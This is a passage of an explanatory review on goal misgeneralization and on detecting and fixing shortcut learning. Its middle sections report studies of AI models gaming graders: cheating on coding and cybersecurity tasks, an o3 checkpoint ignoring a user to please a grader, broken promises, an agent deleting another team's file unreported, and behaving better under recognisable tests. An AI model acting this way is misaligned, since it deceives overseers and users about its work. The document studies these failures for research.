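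An adversary also can't select a level it never encounters. When none of the original levels were distinguishing, editing helped only if the edits could create levels that were. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a further weakness. Once the agent reaches the lowest achievable bound on its regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve, so learning stalls even if it could still improve on other levels. They propose a refined objective that lets learning continue.

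This approach's most important assumption is that the reward remains correct on the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong there. If so, an adversary that searches for high regret could select the levels where the reward is wrong and train the agent on them.

### Goals or habits?

One objection is that calling what the agent learned a "goal" assumes too much. *Bad Habits* (2023) shows that an agent that keeps following the same paths may learn correlations that its own behaviour creates, and form habits that fail when it leaves those paths. *Breaking Habits* (2025) notes that this can happen even when the environment does not change. For example, an agent that always collects a key before entering a corridor could learn to go straight to the locked door whenever it is in the corridor. Someone who placed it in the corridor without the key might think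 its goal was to reach the door.

CoinRun is vulnerable to this objection. Moving right at random collects almost as many coins as the trained agent does, and the agent kept going through the wall at its supposed destination. The rule "move right, and jump if something is in the way" is close to a device in Langosco and colleagues' sense, so the agent might not count as pursuing a goal under their own test.

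The usual reply is that "goal" only describes behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say that a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does, and Shah and colleagues require neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to achieve it. By that standard, the mazes provide better evidence than CoinRun. The agent trained with cheese in the upper right corner reached that corner through mazes with different walls, which a fixed sequence of moves could not do.

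Some evidence also suggests that agents choose consistently between objects they were not trained to reach. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in a maze, some to find a single object and others to find one object in a first stage of training and another in a second. They then offered each agent pairs drawn from 24 objects, some with unfamiliar colours or shapes, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to score every object for each agent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what the original maze seemed to show.

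These results make it unlikely that the agents were acting erratically outside training. But a habit of moving towards whatever most strongly activates an object detector would also produce consistent scores. Distinguishing a goal from this habit would require a situation in which the agent has to behave differently to reach the same object, such as by first moving away from it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that predicts the results of its actions and chooses among them using a biased internal reward. Better predictions normally help an agent in unfamiliar situations, but they would also make this one pursue the wrong goal more competently, so making it more capable could do harm. Langosco and colleagues' experiments do not show that any of their agents had learned to plan in this way.

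## Do current language models learn the task or what the grader checks?

Language models can learn another wrong goal, doing whatever the grader rewards, because their training text includes descriptions of how companies train and grade such models. The agents in CoinRun and the mazes could not have learned this goal because they observed nothing about the grading process.

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches a known one or whether a program passes a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each task, and an attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely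 in proportion to

score of this attempt − average score of all the attempts.

Suppose three of eight attempts to repair a program pass the tests. The average score is 0.375, so training strengthens each passing attempt by 0.625 units and weakens each failing one by 0.375. If one of the three passed by cheating, training strengthens it as much as the two genuine repairs. On a task too hard for the model, a cheat may be the only attempt that passes. Training then strengthens the cheat by 0.875 units and weakens all the genuine attempts.

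Passing the check is therefore correlated with doing the work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks reward the final answer and ignore the steps that led to it, so a valid proof and an invented argument can get the same score. The paper describes reward hacking as a natural result of reducing a complicated aim to one number and then optimising that number hard.

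In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs for cheating. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1 per cent of the time. More than a third of the passes therefore involved cheating, and the pass rate alone overstated what the models could do. Earlier audits had found far less cheating, in 0.3 per cent of logs in one case and 3.4 per cent of successful runs in another.

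Models that cheat usually have a concept of the intended task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited faults in how their tasks were scored. The models' outputs showed awareness that users did not want this, and the models disavowed cheating when asked. A missing concept therefore cannot explain these cases, whereas with CoinRun it was unclear whether the agent could represent the coin.

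Such training could teach a model to do the task, to use a few particular cheats, or to work out what the grader rewards and provide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the last of these reward-seeking, meaning the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader always rewards the right thing, a reward-seeker does as well in training as a model whose goal is to do the task, so reward-seeking may be a case of goal misgeneralization.

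### Reading the reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning mentions graders. One transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected comes from a copy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved partway through training. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained information about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model explicitly set aside the user's request to satisfy the grader.

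Models can act to satisfy a grader without discussing it in their written reasoning. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also cite two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the model's activations in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned grading.

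Anthropic used linear probes to show that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently according to how easy they were to cheat in. When the activations were pushed against the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward in training. This intervention is better evidence than most probe results because it shows that the model used the information.

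### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking without relying on models' reasoning. If a model is trying to satisfy its grader, changing its beliefs about what the grader wants should change what it does. The simplest way to change those beliefs is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. When the researchers tried it, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the users' preferred style rather than the grader's.

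They therefore changed the beliefs by further training the models on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. About 4,600 documents described each preference of each authority. The authority could be the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The documents never showed how AI models behave, so a model could not copy behaviour from them.

An early version of the experiment used documents about only one authority at a time, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that cares only about users might follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. The researchers call this belief transfer. To rule it out, they put two authorities in conflict:

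1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature, such as double quotation marks in code, and users prefer the alternative.
2. Train another copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and record how often each uses the feature.
4. Calculate the gap between them.

The gap is

logit(rate when the grader prefers the feature) − logit(rate when users prefer it),

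where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Logits prevent the gap from shrinking when a feature is already very common or very rare. Going from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does going from 98 to 98.7 per cent, so both count as the same change.

The researchers first tried the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of the four sets of tasks it indicated that the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that copy, and note that gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader before they trained it. The training had still moved the copy's gap towards users. Comparing the gap in two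 versions of a model is therefore more reliable than measuring it in one, because differences in how convincing the documents are could also distort a single measurement.

### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering every pair of authorities, three features of coding style and both directions of conflict. The features were matters of taste, such as the choice of quotation marks. The researchers tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

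The average gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities grew in the grader's favour from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind. The increase was clear on short programming problems and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely.

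Schoen and Nitishinskaya had earlier found that reasoning about graders also increased over this training run. Højmark and colleagues add evidence about behaviour, which matters more if models can act on beliefs about graders without writing about them.

The promise task also tested whether a model would keep its word, which matters more than coding style. The model first had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The documents described a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the published rates.

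| Checkpoint | Promises broken: grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Promises broken: grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any of these documents. Learning that the grader wanted the task finished had little effect, as one would expect if the model already assumed this. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise 91 per cent of the time, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. A developer who saw only that result might have concluded that the model valued honesty. The model behaved similarly in a task where it had a reason to falsify reports.

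These results come from one training run of a model that much newer ones have replaced. The checkpoints also lacked safety training, so they do not show how much reward-seeking remained in the released version of o3. Most of the tasks were short, and in the more complex ones the models often failed to recall what the documents had taught them. The experiment is good evidence that training on automatic checks can increase reward-seeking, but it does not show how large the increase usually is.

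### From cheating to something broader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model that cheats on tests has learned only a few tricks. They applied their method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they cheated. One was based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model used a certain coding style when the grader preferred it than when the other authority did.

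| Model | Before training that led to cheating | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents did not mention the cheats the models had learned, and the choice of style was unrelated to cheating. The training had apparently made both models more inclined to please graders in general. The much smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less deeply.

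Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Anthropic studied reward-seeking models in August 2026 and found that those which learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments with a similar result, and suggest that a model rewarded for cheating learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

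### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models. Its score for reward hacking is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. It counts an agent as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses boundaries it should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

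| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

Results vary very widely between models, which counts against the idea that optimising a simple score makes frequent cheating inevitable. Newer models also tend to do better than older ones from the same company. Small differences are less informative, because the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

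The average can hide cheating that is concentrated in a few scenarios. With 25 scenarios, a score of 0.8 per cent could mean that a model cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others, and 4.1 per cent could mean that it always cheats on one and almost never elsewhere. Anyone choosing a model for a particular job should therefore look at the results for the most similar environment, which Gray Swan also publishes.

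A low rate on such scenarios may not carry over to agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that seldom cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect persisted on a new problem with no record of teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

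Reward-seeking explains only part of this. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, which fits an attempt to please the grader. But most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which an agent that cared only about the grader's verdict would have had little reason to do. Some agents may have imitated what they saw.

### Better behaviour, or better behaviour in tests?

A model may behave well when it notices signs of a test and less well otherwise. A public benchmark such as Gray Swan's could then give it a low cheating score even if it cheated much more in ordinary work. Højmark and colleagues warn more generally that a reward-seeker has a reason to do well on any evaluation it recognises, so a good result cannot distinguish it from a model that would behave well without supervision.

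Low scores may also mean that the newer models are better behaved and would not cheat even if nobody were checking. Gray Swan's rates alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because they all come from tests.

The effect of warnings also does not show whether models learned the task or what the grader checks. In the study by Kouremetis, prompts that prohibited cheating and warned of consequences reduced it from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. A model that cares what users want might stop cheating because the prompt forbids it, and a reward-seeker might stop because cheating now means failing. The prompts combined an instruction with a threat of failure, so it is unclear which the models responded to. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more when warned.

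A better test would put the two motives in conflict, for example by telling the model that the grader checks only the result while the user wants honest work. A reward-seeking model should then cheat more, and a model that follows the user should cheat less. But GPT-5.5 recognised a prompt of this kind as a test, and other capable models might too. Instilling the same beliefs by training the model on documents reduces that risk, but outsiders usually can't train the models at the top of Gray Swan's table.

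## How can such an error be found before it matters?

Most classifiers and reward models can't recognise when they are being tested and behave better in response, so the main difficulty in testing them is knowing what to vary. The right method depends on how much the tester already suspects.

### Changing one feature at a time

A tester who suspects a particular feature can score the model separately on each combination of that feature and the label. Suppose a website uses a classifier to find toxic comments, and someone suspects that it reacts to any mention of a religion. A test on 1,000 comments might give these invented results:

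| Comments | Number | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no religion mentioned | 850 | 833 (98%) |
| Toxic, no religion mentioned | 60 | 48 (80%) |
| Harmless, religion mentioned | 70 | 42 (60%) |
| Toxic, religion mentioned | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| All | 1,000 | 942 (94.2%) |

The overall score looks good, but the classifier wrongly flags 40 per cent of the harmless comments that mention a religion. Even if it flagged all of them, the overall score would still be 90 per cent, because these comments make up so little of the test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports a real gap of this kind. The language model BERT, trained on a collection of online comments, was right 92.6 per cent of the time on average but only 59.0 per cent in the worst of 16 groups, each of which paired one of eight identities with one of the two labels.

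A low subgroup score does not prove that the feature causes the errors, because comments about religion may also be longer or angrier than others. A contrast test, also called a counterfactual test, changes the feature and keeps everything else as similar as possible. For example, the tester could change "My Catholic neighbours are moving out" to "My neighbours are moving out". If the classifier's probability of "toxic" falls from 0.70 to 0.15, the change is 0.55. The average change over many pairs estimates how much the classifier depends on the feature.

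Ravuru and Srivastava automated the procedure. A language model proposes features and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests identify the features associated with a label. A language model then rewrites examples to remove a feature, and a different model checks that the correct label has not changed.

They tried this on a task in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contrast tests confirmed nine of ten suspected shortcuts in BERT and six in RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger initial training. In the data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither model relied on this pattern. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not show that a model uses it.

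The edits are imperfect. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. When several suspected features occurred together, the language model usually removed them all at once, so the measured effect may be larger than that of any single feature. The method also can't find shortcuts such as topic or style, which are hard to express as a short program.

### Auditing the data before training

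A tester may have a list of possible shortcuts without suspecting any one in particular. Medical data sets, for example, often record each patient's age and sex and the date of each image. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool, G-AUDIT, that ranks such attributes by risk. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's publication in July 2026.

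G-AUDIT measures two things. An attribute's utility is how much it helps to predict the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label given the attribute),

where H is uncertainty, measured here in bits. In the original tank collection, half the photographs show a tank, so H(label) is 1 bit. The weather removes all of this uncertainty, so its utility is 1. If 75 per cent of the tank photographs and 25 per cent of the others were cloudy, knowing the weather would leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and its utility would be 0.19. G-AUDIT also adjusts the result for chance and for the number of categories.

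Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the data. For example, the photographer's name might predict the label perfectly, but a classifier that sees only the picture can't use it unless the photographer leaves some trace in the pixels. To measure detectability, the researchers train a separate network to predict the attribute and calculate how much information its predictions carry about the true value.

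If one hospital treats most of the serious cases, a network might guess the hospital by recognising the disease. The hospital would then seem detectable even if it left no trace of its own in the images. Where the disease determines what the image looks like, Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks on the ill and the healthy cases.

They applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

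| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size carry the most risk, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, but a network could still detect the original size.

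The utilities are small, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much harm attributes with such small utilities could do. They added an easily detected artificial mark with a chosen utility to the images, trained a classifier on them, and then reversed the link between mark and label in the test data. When the mark's utility matched that of the riskiest real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, because a real attribute is harder to detect and its correlation with the label may never reverse.

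Skin colour's utility of zero means only that it does not help predict the label in this collection. A classifier could still work worse on some skin colours than others. One attribute can also stand in for another. In a set of hospital notes, clinical specialty predicted the label better than race or sex on two of three tasks. But one specialty had only female patients and another had about 95 per cent Black patients, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat female or Black patients differently.

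G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that somebody recorded. It would not have listed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs, but it might have flagged the date of each picture, which is easy to record. An expert still has to decide whether a highly ranked attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate clue. Because the audit takes place before training, it can't show whether the trained model uses the attribute.

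*ShortKit-ML* uses a set of detectors to check a trained model's internal representation for shortcuts. In a benchmark of twelve detectors on artificial data, three reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven to agree eliminated these false alarms, but this rule would also have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five detected.

### Models that disagree

If nobody can list the candidates, one option is to train several models that fit the same data in different ways. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, do this by comparing the models' input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For each pair of models, training adds the penalty

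cos²(angle between the two input gradients).

Suppose a tank photograph consists of two numbers, one for the sky and one for the tank. A model that uses only the sky has a gradient that points along (1, 0). If a second model also uses only the sky, the penalty is 1. If it uses both numbers equally, its gradient points along (1, 1) and the penalty is 0.5. If it uses only the tank, the penalty is 0. Training therefore pushes the second model towards using the tank, even though no one specified that the tank matters.

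With real images, models can satisfy this penalty by relying on different individual pixels, which reveals nothing useful. Teney and colleagues therefore add another penalty that makes models respond to the kinds of variation found in natural images.

They tested the method on images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one tile was enough to determine the label. In each test, only one tile matched the label and the others were random. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary model and of the best of eight models trained with the penalties and then briefly tuned. The last column gives the accuracy a model could achieve by training on the same kind of images as the test.

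| Tile that matches the label | Ordinary training (%) | Best of eight models (%) | Trained on test-like images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| House number | 50.0 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Clothing | about 50 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Vehicle | 50.0 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

Ordinary training learned to use only the digit, while the eight models together learned to use all four tiles. A developer can run such models on unlabelled pictures and inspect the ones they classify differently. For example, a model that detects weather and a model that detects tanks would give different answers for a picture of a tank in sunshine, and a person looking at the picture would see which is right.

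Two methods developed at the same time train only two models and directly push them to disagree about pictures from outside the training data. Teney and colleagues point out that two models can't find four features.

Their own method needs suitable unlabelled pictures. In the four-tile experiment, they used both the training and test images to learn what natural variation looks like, so the pictures included the combinations missing from training. In the tank story, somebody would still have had to photograph tanks in sunshine, though the photographs would not have needed labels.

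Choosing among the models is also difficult. On tissue images from a new hospital, an ordinary classifier was 68.4 per cent accurate at spotting tumours, and the best of 12 diverse models was 81.6 per cent accurate. But the researchers used labels from the new hospital to identify the best model, and accuracy at the original hospitals did not predict which it would be. A small labelled sample may be enough, since accuracy on 1 per cent of the new hospital's images correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest.

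### Maps of what influenced the answer

Saliency maps exposed the insect classifier's reliance on bubbles, but they may not reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested such explanations on models trained on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs. In some of the training sets, they added a signal to one class, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other pictures made it predict that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

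When a picture contained a tag, the maps highlighted it for both the faulty models and the sound models, even though the sound models ignored the tag. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. With the simplest kind of map, the faulty model for hand X-rays scored 0.65 and the sound one 0.56. For dogs, the sound model scored higher than the faulty one, at 0.76 against 0.71. The maps also didn't reliably show when a model relied on blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

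They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who did not know about the possible shortcuts gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with a saliency map. The maps raised doubts but did not lead people to reject the model. When the researchers told people what to look for, the median with a saliency map was still 3. It fell to 2 only with a different method, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user names.

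*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Saliency maps can also suggest what to test next. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a saliency map for a simple grid world led the researchers to suspect that a learned reward followed a different rule from the true one, although the two closely matched on the training data. They confirmed this by trying the learned reward in a changed environment, where its values were significantly different.

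### Finding features in preference data

Human preferences are especially hard to interpret because two options usually differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes, but in a standard preference model, Brown's earlier place in the alphabet is an equally plausible reason.

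A sparse autoencoder can help find the features that affect a model's output. This network learns to rewrite a long list of numbers, such as the model's activations, as a combination of a few features, which people can often name. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an early forum post, applied the technique to a reward model to find the features that most raised or lowered its score.

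Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied it to the preference data instead:

1. Convert both answers in each pair to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the difference from an average of four active features out of 32.
3. Have a language model name each feature from pairs in which it is strong, and check the name on other pairs.
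4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

Across seven data sets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. The features' improvement over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, was about two thirds of the reward model's.

In data from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, the strongest preference was against refusals, which were 31 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues found that users often preferred toxic content to a refusal, so a reward model trained on these votes could learn to favour harmful answers. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, safety on a standard benchmark improved by 37 per cent with no loss in overall performance, which suggests that these votes had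 influenced the model.

The method can find only features that vary within pairs. If both answers in every pair express secular values, the data can't show whether people prefer secular or traditional ones. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, because the lists of numbers probably don't represent correctness. So their analysis can't show whether raters prefer longer answers to mathematics questions for their length or because those answers are more often right.

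A feature can also get a misleading name. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained a sparse autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. A small set of its features separated the two groups cleanly. Calling them features of good reasoning could have been misleading, because 99 per cent of the high-reward attempts contained a final answer in a box, compared with 69 per cent of the others. Length, a properly closed reasoning section and a boxed answer alone separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.70. The study is small and its results come from single runs, but its test of how well such surface properties separate the groups is easy to run and worth copying.

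Another approach is to ask a language model why someone might prefer one answer to another. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates such explanations for a reward model's scores, tests them with counterfactuals and discards those that fail. It produced six suspected biases from 50 pairs of answers, including preferences for redundant detail and prestigious-sounding language. However, a language model's list can miss most of the ways in which answers differ. The dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues obtained from a language model accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation among chatbot answers, compared with roughly 14 to 17 per cent among moral dilemmas, films and wines.

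### Training a new policy on the finished reward

Developers often train a reward model and a policy together. The policy produces behaviour, people compare examples of it, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated scores. The final reward model may be faulty even if the policy ends up behaving well, because the policy learned much of its behaviour from earlier versions of the reward model.

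McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, check for such errors by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. They tried this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, but they varied how long the original policy trained, up to 8 million steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward models and five new policies on each. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse.

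The likely reason is that a well-trained policy produces mostly good runs, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons involving bad ones. A new policy behaves badly at first, and the reward model has learned little about such behavior. A developer who watched only the original policy would have concluded that extra training helped.

A more direct example is a grid world with an inside half and an outside half, joined by a narrow gap, where the true reward is for staying inside. The original policy seldom went outside, so the data included little from that half, and the reward models mistakenly gave some outside squares very high scores. Almost as many new policies did substantially worse than the original as did substantially better, and the worse ones got almost no true reward.

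A test can also miss an error if it is too short. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to correct faulty rewards in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, then trained new policies on the corrected rewards. These policies did nearly as well as possible in all three settings. But in the glucose simulation, performance got worse when training continued for much longer than it had during the correction.

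Retraining doesn't require a list of suspected features, because the training process searches for behaviour that scores well. However, someone still has to judge that behaviour. McKinney and colleagues could judge it with a true reward, but a chatbot developer would need people to read the new policy's answers, and those people might share the original raters' biases. Retraining may also miss a fault that a stronger training method would find.

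### What a test can vary

A test can reveal an error only if it includes a case where the error matters, and somebody has to think of that case or have a way to generate it. Changing thirty features one at a time takes only thirty tests, but a model that errs only when two particular features appear together could pass them all.

A test that finds no error is hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for shortcuts in a benchmark of preferences between chatbot answers, using short programs as candidate features. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates had a significant association with the preferred answer. The researchers could not tell whether this part had no shortcuts or had some that their programs could not express. The inductive bias probe has a similar limit, because it can only compare a model with a world model that somebody has proposed.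 Testing a capable agent may also change its behaviour.

Features that nobody has listed can differ in data from an independent source, as they did in the Indiana X-rays used to test Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network. But a lower score on such data does not show what caused the drop, and the test will miss a shortcut that also works at the new source.

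## Can training make a model rely on the intended property?

More of the same data won't stop a model from relying on a shortcut. In the tank story, a cloud detector fits the 200 photographs as well as a tank detector does, so the photographs don't show which one the developers want. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes a similar point with a linear model. If an intended feature and a merely correlated one play much the same role in generating the data, the model can't distinguish them even with infinitely many examples.

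Any method that works must therefore add information. Pretraining sometimes provides it, as the simulated patterns apparently did for the alloy network, but developers can also add it more deliberately.

### Examples that break the correlation

Counterfactual augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, with one feature changed and the label still correct. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) describes SPIRE, a tool that does this for photographs. One classifier recognised tennis rackets partly by the people who appeared with them. When SPIRE removed the people from pictures that also contained rackets, the classifier's answer about the racket changed 63 per cent of the time. SPIRE then alters the training set until people appear in half of the pictures with rackets and half of those without, so that the presence of a person no longer helps predict a racket.

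The alterations can create a new shortcut. Suppose the tool covers people with grey boxes, but only in pictures that also contain a racket. Every picture with a grey box then shows a racket, so the classifier can learn to look for boxes instead of rackets. Too many altered pictures can also make the classifier less accurate on natural ones.

A program can generate the alterations, but somebody still has to judge them. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person compares each original picture with its altered version and decides whether to add the altered one to the training data. In most of the experiments, a network trained on data without the false correlation makes this decision instead. As a control, the researchers also tried accepting pictures at random, because extra pictures might improve a classifier even if the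 judgements added nothing.

A few examples can be enough, as Langosco and colleagues found when they moved the coin in a small number of CoinRun's training levels. But such examples correct only the correlation they break. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) recommends edits that control for a specific feature, and warns that discarding examples until the feature and the label are independent might not work. For instance, the word "not" doesn't by itself determine whether two sentences contradict each other, but a model that learned to ignore it would make new mistakes.

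### Labels for groups

If the training data already contain some counterexamples, developers can mark them instead of making new ones. The standard benchmark is Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. In 95 per cent of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird's usual habitat. The other 240 images show land birds on water or waterbirds on land, and the smaller of these two groups has only 56 images.

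A classifier that used only the background would be right about 95 per cent of the training images and wrong about all 240 of the others. A classifier that used only the bird might be right 93 per cent of the time in every group. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it favours the background. Group-robust training instead looks for the

smallest, over models, of [largest, over groups, of the average error in that group],

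which favours the bird. This resembles minimax regret training, with labelled groups instead of levels chosen by an adversary. Group DRO, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, approximates the objective by giving more weight during training to the groups with the highest error. It needs a group label for every training example.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a much cheaper method:

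1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group, and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

The table shows accuracy in the group where each method did worst.

| Task | Correlated feature | Ordinary training (%) | Group DRO (%) | New last layer (%) |
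|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | Background | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
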